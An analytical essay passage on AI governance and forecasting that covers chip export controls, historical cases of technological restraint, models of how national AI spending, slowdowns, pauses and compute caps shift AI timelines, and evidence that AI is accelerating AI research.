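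People who think the controls backfired point to the Chinese chip industry. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made in China, which surprised many American officials. In 2024 the Chinese government raised a new chip fund of 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, and China spent a record sum on chip-making equipment. Before the controls, Chinese AI companies had little reason to choose Huawei over Nvidia. By cutting off the better product, Washington gave Huawei the kind of early customers that Fairchild once had in the Air Force and NASA. When sales of Nvidia's H20 became legal again in 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it, which suggests they valued the protection from foreign competition.

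The controls did not cause all of this growth. China had been subsidising its chip makers through a large national fund since 2014. Some of Huawei's AI chips also contained parts that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made for an intermediary, apparently without knowing the real customer. The controls probably sped up China's domestic industry, but for now they have left its AI developers with fewer and worse chips. If the industry catches up, those developers could eventually have more chips than they would have had without the controls.

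### Withdrawing a finished model

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls on AI models themselves, forcing Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the government's approach as licensing in practice.

Customers lost access for 19 days, but AI progress wasn't necessarily delayed by that long. Anthropic had already trained the models, and withdrawing them from sale doesn't erase them or stop work on their successors. Wartime contractors under secrecy orders were in a similar position, since they could keep using inventions that outsiders could not see.

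A longer ban on release could slow development indirectly, because sales help pay for the next training run, users reveal faults, and outside researchers use the models in their own work. Companies that expected frequent bans might also invest less. A government that wants to delay a capability from being created would have to restrict training, because the capability already exists by the time the government can ban its release.

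### Technologies with good substitutes

Restraints on the use of a technology have sometimes lasted for decades. Barnett and colleagues expect bans to fail when a technology brings quick gains and has no substitute. They argue that nuclear power could be restrained because coal, oil and gas can replace it.

Nuclear power fits this pattern. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, while France still gets most of its electricity from them. Germany restricted only its own use, and engineers elsewhere kept improving the technology. Cost also held back nuclear power, because new reactors in the United States had become very expensive compared with gas plants.

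Human cloning has no close substitute, so Barnett and colleagues base their argument on time instead. A clone would take decades to give any country an advantage, and cloning has been feasible for only about one generation, so the bans may have prevented little that anyone urgently wanted. The bans also let scientists keep improving the technique in animals. British scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and Chinese scientists had cloned monkeys by 2018.

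Drago objects that new substitutes can be developed, as when subsidies helped make solar and wind power competitive with fossil fuels. He argues that a technology with large harms creates a market for a less harmful version, and he wants developers to build AI that helps workers to compete with AI that replaces them. If he is right, a state could make it possible to restrict a technology later by funding an alternative first. But renewable energy took decades to become competitive, and AI developers may move too fast to allow that much time.

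Nuclear weapons are harder for the substitutes argument to explain. Barnett and colleagues use them as their example of a technology too powerful to stop, and several countries did build them. But most of the 31 to 38 national programmes started or considered ended without a bomb. A defender could answer that many of these countries had a substitute in the protection of a nuclear-armed ally, which is plausible for West Germany or Japan. But if a military alliance counts as a substitute, almost any successful restraint will turn out to have had one, and the theory can no longer predict which restraints will fail.

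### Paths untaken

The count of nuclear programmes comes from *Paths Untaken* (2022), a Verfassungsblog essay by AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas. He lists technologies that governments or companies delayed, abandoned or never built, including atomic aircraft, weather weapons and a Soviet forerunner of the internet. The American physicist Edward Teller planned a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. Maas has since said that his survey includes about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need investigation.

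He thinks people underestimate how often restraint happens, because they remember the weapons that were built while abandoned designs get little attention. People also tend to assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked. In some of his cases, the technology was abandoned because of a treaty, public pressure or fear of the risks, and in others because of a quarrel between departments.

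The list shows the variety of cases, but it can't give a success rate because nobody knows how many restraints people attempted. Many entries also have competing explanations. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to a taste for touring and the view that petrol cars were more masculine, but weak batteries are at least as good an explanation. He includes DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, although the agency was moving money towards more promising work and much of the research continued. He also suggests that early investment in symbolic AI may have delayed neural networks by decades, but for the 2012 image-recognition result, a delay of two or three years is more consistent with the hardware available.

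England's sawmills are a more instructive example. According to Maas, investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. This belief was enough to deter them without any enforcement because a sawmill was a modest local investment and the investors who held back had no foreign rival about to overtake them.

Maas considers restraint on AI a backup strategy worth studying, but doesn't predict that it would succeed. Countries found it easiest to give up technologies that took a long time to build, earned no money during development and belonged to a single institution. AI earns money at every stage, and many companies develop it.

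### Restraining oneself, a rival or everyone

The record of independent inventors suggests that a country that restrains itself can delay the world by no more than its lead over the next developer, and may not delay it at all if it is not in the lead. Leó Szilárd, a physicist who foresaw the atomic bomb, urged colleagues to keep their research on nuclear fission secret. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews studies of his campaign and of the wartime bomb project. One finds that Szilárd had limited success at best. Another, by the philosopher Toby Ord, notes that Soviet spies got the key ideas from Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory, and concludes that even security like that would not keep a rival AI project far behind. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, four years after the United States.

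Slowing a rival that is behind doesn't change the date when somebody first reaches a capability. American chip controls may have put Chinese models a few months further back, but the first model at each new level would still have come from an American company. The controls could even slow the leader a little, by reducing Nvidia's revenue or weakening the competition that pushes the leader to move faster. Their main effect is on the gap between the two countries, which may matter a great deal for security.

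An agreement among all developers could produce a much longer delay, but it is the hardest kind of restraint to arrange. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled uranium and all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz also reviews, think the Soviets saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. They argue that the later Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from everyone else.

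Even countries willing to adopt export controls may define their obligations loosely. In 1998 the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which had replaced COCOM, agreed to lift controls on mass-market encryption with keys of up to 64 bits, and the Clinton administration expected them to control anything stronger. But each country kept the right to decide for itself. Reports that American intelligence was spying on European businesses then made European governments keener on strong encryption. In June 2000 the European Union ended its controls on encryption trade among its members and with close partners, and the United States did much the same the following month.

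## Models of what more or less money would do to AI timelines

Governments considering a national AI programme, or a limit on AI, want to know how many months it would add to or remove from AI timelines. Forecasters estimate this with small mathematical models that turn a budget into a date. These models have an advantage over most arguments about the Army and ENIAC because they include a baseline that later events can contradict. Events have already tested the baselines of two models from 2025, one of a large increase in spending and one of a slowdown.

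### From dollars to dates

The price and speed of chips determine how much compute a budget buys. An AI company uses some of its compute to train models and some to run experiments that find better training methods. The gains from more training compute and better methods multiply. If a company trains with ten times as many operations, and its methods have become three times as efficient, the model is as good as one trained with thirty times as many operations and the old methods. Forecasters call this adjusted figure effective compute. They then assume some relationship between effective compute and ability, and calculate when ability reaches a chosen level.

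The hardest step to model is the one from experiments to better methods. Most forecasters borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research drives growth. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use this version, in which ∝ means "is proportional to":

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

- A is the efficiency of training methods. If A is 10, a run does as well as one ten times larger would have done with the methods of the starting year.
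- dA/dt is how fast A is rising at a given moment.
- E is the compute that goes into experiments.
- λ (lambda) sets how much extra experiments help. If λ is 1, twice the compute finds improvements twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, that takes four times the compute, for example because experiments run side by side partly duplicate each other.
- β (beta) sets how much harder improvements become to find as methods get better. If β is 1 and E stays the same, methods that are already twice as good improve at half the percentage rate.

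Dividing both sides by A shows that the percentage growth of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That growth can stay steady only if E^λ and A^β grow at the same rate, which happens when methods improve at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. One estimate for OpenAI puts λ/β at about 0.95, so methods there improve almost as fast as experimental compute grows. If that compute stopped growing, methods would keep improving for a while, but more and more slowly.

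### A national project at Apollo's share of GDP

In July 2025 Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, worked out what the United States could train if it spent as large a share of its economy on AI as it spent on NASA at the peak of the Apollo programme. That share was 0.8 percent of GDP, or about $244 billion a year. Their calculation for Epoch AI goes like this:

1. The government spends $244 billion a year for three years, 80 percent of it on hardware.
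2. In the first year a dollar buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second, and in each later year it buys 30 percent more.
3. By the end the government owns chips with a combined rating of about 1.7 × 10²² operations a second.
4. It trains one model for 100 days. The chips reach 40 percent of their rated speed, and low-precision arithmetic doubles the number of operations they can do.

The result is 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. Extending the trend in Nvidia's sales to American companies gave a second estimate of about 3 × 10²⁹, from chips equivalent to 27 million Nvidia H100s. The headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027 lies between the two, and Berg and Ho estimate that it is about two years ahead of trend.

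Two years is a slight overestimate. The largest run at the time, for xAI's Grok 3, used about 4 × 10²⁶ operations, so the project's run would be 500 times larger. At fourfold growth a year, the trend would reach that size in four and a half years, in the summer of 2029, a little over a year and a half after the project. At fivefold growth, the gap is only about a year.

Little of the project's lead comes from extra money. Berg and Ho found that American buyers would spend an average of about $230 billion a year on AI hardware if existing trends continued, nearly as much as the project would. The project gets ahead by training one model on chips that companies would have divided between training rival models and serving customers.

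That is why pooling matters so much in their estimate. They calculate that merging existing compute alone would give the largest developer four to five times as much and move scaling forward by about a year. The formula log F / log G gives a similar shift of 12 to 14 months, with F between 4 and 5 and compute growing fourfold a year.

But this is a year of compute growth, which is less than a year of AI progress. If methods also improve threefold a year, effective compute grows twelvefold a year, and a four- to fivefold gain in training compute alone equals only seven or eight months of progress. The same correction cuts the two-year lead to about 13 months. The merged project could make up some of the difference by sharing discoveries that rival companies now keep secret, or by running larger experiments.

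Electricity would not necessarily stop the project. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but power companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and a wartime production law would let the government put its orders first. Still, the chips would need about eight times the power capacity of the biggest site operating in September 2026, which Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists at 946 megawatts.

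### What private spending leaves for the state

The baseline has changed since July 2025. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan up to $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), compared with about $410 billion in 2025. The 2026 figure is about 2.4 percent of American GDP, three times Apollo's share. It includes buildings, foreign sites and Amazon's warehouses as well as AI hardware in the United States, but even half of it would be 1.5 times the size of the imagined national project.

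A government that added $244 billion a year now would gain much less than Berg and Ho's two years. The shift also depends on how fast compute is growing. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. The table uses the 2.5-fold rate and the older fourfold trend in training runs.

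| What the government does | Gain in compute | Shift at 2.5-fold growth | Shift at fourfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds $244 billion to $740 billion | 1.33 times | 4 months | 2 months |
| Adds $244 billion, if only half of private spending counts | 1.66 times | 7 months | 4 months |
| Adds $244 billion, but factories can't make more chips | none | 0 | 0 |
| Merges the four companies' spending, compared with the largest alone | 3.4 times | 16 months | 11 months |

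A fixed sum also shifts timelines less each year as private spending grows. If the companies spent 80 percent more in 2027, as they plan to in 2026, the four-month shift in the first row would shrink to about two months.

Berg and Ho counted three years of spending from 2025, and that timetable has also slipped. If the same programme started in January 2027, it would end after the fourfold trend had already reached 2 × 10²⁹ operations, although by then it could buy better chips and train a larger model.

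The state could still contribute mainly by concentrating chips, which would mostly redirect chips that would exist anyway. It could also use legal powers over land and electricity supply that no company has.

### What the model leaves out

Early computing gives some reasons to expect a smaller effect than the formula suggests. Berg and Ho's estimate has no term for staff, and a crash programme would have to hire the people who now work for private developers. Military work in the 1940s and 1950s took engineers away from civilian projects at NCR and IBM. A merged AI project could likewise end promising work at the laboratories it absorbed, and an estimate based on chips would leave out that loss.

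The government would also have a smaller share of the market than it did when federal agencies were almost the only buyers of the first integrated circuits. If Washington added $244 billion to $740 billion of other spending, it would account for about a quarter of the total. Under Wright's law, the extra orders might eventually make chips cheaper. In the short run they would more likely raise prices, because AI companies already order as many advanced chips as they can get. Berg and Ho mention this effect but do not estimate it.

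Some steps also take time even when money is available, as when Fairchild had to repair its yields to fill the Apollo orders. Berg and Ho expect similar delays in AI, where a training run hundreds of times larger than the last needs a series of smaller trial runs first. They think this is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more people than expected. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's stock of compute adds about a year to the time needed to build it. At that rate, fourfold annual growth in compute would slow to about 2.4-fold, close to the present growth in chip sales.

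### What a slowdown would do

Whitfill and colleagues modelled the opposite case, measuring AI ability by time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled people to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. An AI with a 50 percent time horizon of two hours should succeed half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

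The derivation has four steps:

1. Time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of methods A.
2. If effective compute grows by 1 percent, the horizon grows by γ (gamma) percent. So the growth rate of the horizon is γ times the growth rates of C and A added together.
3. By Jones's equation, A eventually grows at λ/β times the rate of experimental compute E.
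4. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, then

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

This makes horizon growth proportional to compute growth only if γ stays the same. Whitfill and colleagues argue that it has, because compute and the horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, and a change in γ would have changed at least one of those rates. If their argument is right, halving the growth rate of compute eventually halves the growth rate of the horizon.

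They checked γ on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each developer used nearly the same methods across several model sizes, so differences in ability within a family should come from compute. On logarithmic scales, one shared slope explained 91 percent of the variation in time horizon within each group of results, and 95 percent after they corrected for models trained on too little text for their size. The slope was about 0.45. With λ/β at 0.95, this implies that fourfold growth in compute a year doubles the horizon about every seven months, which matches the observed rate.

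This result is reassuring, but the evidence for it is thin. The test covers two model families, the Qwen horizons are estimated from other benchmarks, and the slope seemed to flatten a little for the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues don't regard it as decisive.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute grows at nearly its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. AI that can do month-long tasks half the time then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, month-long tasks come seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because the slowdown begins before AI is close to them. If the flattening slope is real, the delays are longer, and even week-long tasks are delayed by seven years instead of two.

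As a simpler case, suppose compute grows twofold a year for three years instead of fourfold, and then returns to its old rate. This halves the logarithmic growth rate during those years. At the end of them, the world has an eighth of the compute it would have had, which puts it a year and a half behind at fourfold growth. The next table shows the wait for each milestone under the old doubling time and under a faster one, starting from a horizon of 16 hours and counting a month of work as 167 hours and a year as 2,000.

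| Milestone at 50 percent success | Seven-month doubling, no slowdown | Seven-month doubling, slowdown | Four-month doubling, no slowdown | Four-month doubling, slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks of one month | 24 months | 42 months | 14 months | 27 months |
| Tasks of one year | 49 months | 67 months | 28 months | 46 months |

In this model, three years of slower compute growth delay an AI milestone by at most 18 months. The delay is shorter if AI reaches the milestone before the slow period ends, as with month-long tasks, where it is four months. The lost time is never made up, because compute growth returns to its old rate but from a lower level.

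### The slowdown forecast in 2026

Growth in chip sales has already slowed by about as much as in this example, from sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year, which is half as fast on a logarithmic scale. If the growth of AI companies' research compute had slowed by the same proportion, the model would predict that the horizon now doubles every 14 months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) instead puts the doubling time at about four months.

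At that pace, a horizon of 16 hours in May 2026 would grow to a month by the summer of 2027. That is about two years before Whitfill and colleagues' baseline date and six years before the date they forecast under a slowdown.

The test is imperfect. Worldwide chip sales are a rough proxy for one company's research compute, and Epoch AI pointed out that a company can keep growing its training runs fivefold a year for a year or two by giving them a larger share of its chips. The slowdown in sales may therefore affect AI models later. The forecast also assumed little slowing before 2028. But the model doesn't explain why the horizon would grow faster while compute growth stayed level or fell.

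Part of the problem may be how time horizons are measured. METR has warned since May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its task set contains too few long tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This undermines the assumption that γ is constant, since the same increase in compute would lengthen the horizon by different percentages at different points.

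The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than the individual measurements. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 percent. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a four-month doubling time, an error that large shifts the estimated date of a milestone by about five months.

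In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports new tests with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, progress remained exponential on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but AI did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

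Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with OpenAI's and Google's reports on the tasks their own employees give to AI. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated time horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Whitfill's forecast dates could therefore be too early for ordinary work inside a company, even if they are too late for benchmark tasks.

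### When AI does part of the research

The slowdown model assumes that only compute limits the search for better methods. This leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up the search. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this, and METR has since found evidence of such a speedup.

METR staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute and staff. They conclude in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the central estimate from benchmark scores is 1.9 times the old rate, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI causes about 80 percent of the acceleration and is confident that faster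 growth in training compute is not a cause. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much of the acceleration comes from AI.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculates from METR's figures that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that even the most aggressive version of their model, less than three months old, gave less than a 4 percent chance of such a speed-up by November. They now expect AI that can replace a company's whole research staff to arrive in 2027.

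Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much research labour must increase for the pace of overall AI progress to double. Training compute is growing at its old rate, so methods must improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments have not sped up, labour must rise by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Improvements also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so she puts the present increase in labour at about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

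Whitfill and colleagues have a version of their model with labour in it, which gives a rough idea of what this does to their result. Using their estimates for OpenAI:

growth of time horizon ∝ 1.31 × growth of compute + 0.64 × growth of research labour

The original model counts only human staff, whose number grows 1.6-fold a year. In that model, halving compute growth slows the horizon's growth by about 45 percent. If AI instead multiplies effective labour tenfold in a year, the horizon grows about 1.7 times as fast, and halving compute growth slows it by only 25 percent. The match with the AI Futures Project's 1.7 means little, because Cotra derived her tenfold figure from the same speed-up. The drop from 45 to 25 percent is more useful. If AI supplies much of the labour, holding back compute delays progress by less than the original model implies.

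However, AI researchers run on chips, so a cut in compute also cuts the number a company can run, and a national project that bought more chips could run more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats the compute for running models as a separate input for this reason. If AI researchers and experiments can't substitute for each other, the scarcer of the two limits progress, and money for compute could matter more than it did when people did all the research.

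The same paper gives a condition for AI progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or compute. Each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. The estimate in September 2026 was about 9 percent and rising. Below 15 percent, progress still depends on growing budgets, so a state can slow it by restricting them. A restriction could still slow progress above that threshold, but would not make it fade.

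Not everyone accepts that AI caused Anthropic's acceleration. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread that is still updated, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to explain it. The usual explanation for that jump is large-scale training of models to reason. Anthropic's jump in late 2025 was about the same size, so it could be the same change arriving later. METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes every developer's models, which fits this view. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code but did not significantly speed up its progress.

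The reasoning explanation also weakens the slowdown model, because a new training method sped up progress without a matching rise in the growth of compute. Either way, the ratio between compute and time horizon from 2019 to 2025 is not a sound basis for forecasting what a budget cut would do in 2027.

### Pauses and caps

Whitfill and colleagues modelled an unintended slowdown. Two papers from late 2026 model deliberate restraint, and both allow AI to speed up its own development. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economist's paper, covers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outdoes top experts at virtually every intellectual task. The AI Futures Project guesses that this period lasts 18 months at full speed. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of research compute, compute doubles every six months, and research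 with the final AI is ten times as fast as with the first one, given the same compute.

A pause works differently here from the way most people imagine it, because chip factories don't stop. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple possibilities. Either a laboratory that pauses catches up afterwards to where it would have been, or it resumes at the old rate and stays behind by the length of the pause. Gan's equations give an answer in between, which depends on what the restraint covers:

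| Restraint | Length of the 18-month period | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research stops for the first 12 months while compute keeps growing | 23 months | 5 months |
| The same 12-month pause, but starting in month 15 | 29 months | 11 months |
| Research and compute growth both stop for the first 12 months | 30 months | 12 months |
| Compute grows at half the rate throughout | 22 months | 4 months |
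| Compute stays at its starting level throughout | 32 months | 14 months |

An early one-year pause therefore delays the end by only five months if the laboratory then uses everything it has. It returns to four times as much compute, does research twice as fast as it would have, and recovers more than half the lost time. A late pause causes a longer delay because the laboratory has little work left in which to catch up. Freezing compute for the whole period causes the longest delay, even though research never stops.

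These figures depend on compute doubling every six months. If it doubled every nine months, as chip sales now do, and the period still took 18 months, the early pause would gain nearly seven months.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which uses much the same model, finds that AI needs about 15 of the 18 months to get halfway and three months for the rest. Governments that waited until AI was halfway to start talks would probably still be negotiating when the 18 months ended.

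Gan wants a laboratory that starts a year late to stay a year behind its original schedule. Since compute quadruples in a year, the laboratory can then follow its original path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and spend the rest on safety research. In Gan's main scenario, such a plan cuts the chance of losing control of AI from 75 percent to 8 percent. Both numbers come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. The same group thinks a rival country would need about a year to catch up with a leader that stopped, so a country acting alone couldn't delay much longer than that without losing its lead.

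A government might instead cap the size of training runs, which are easier to inspect than research, but the cap would become less effective as methods improve. *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. If training compute would otherwise grow fourfold a year, effective compute under a fixed cap would still grow at 44 percent of its old rate on the low estimate and 75 percent on the high one. Eventually a dangerous model might need so little compute that inspectors could not find the machines.

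That calculation assumes that methods keep improving as before. A cap that also covered experiments would slow that improvement, but some advances need very little compute. One is layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a stable range. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* notes that it sped up the much smaller networks of 2016 and that developers still often use it.
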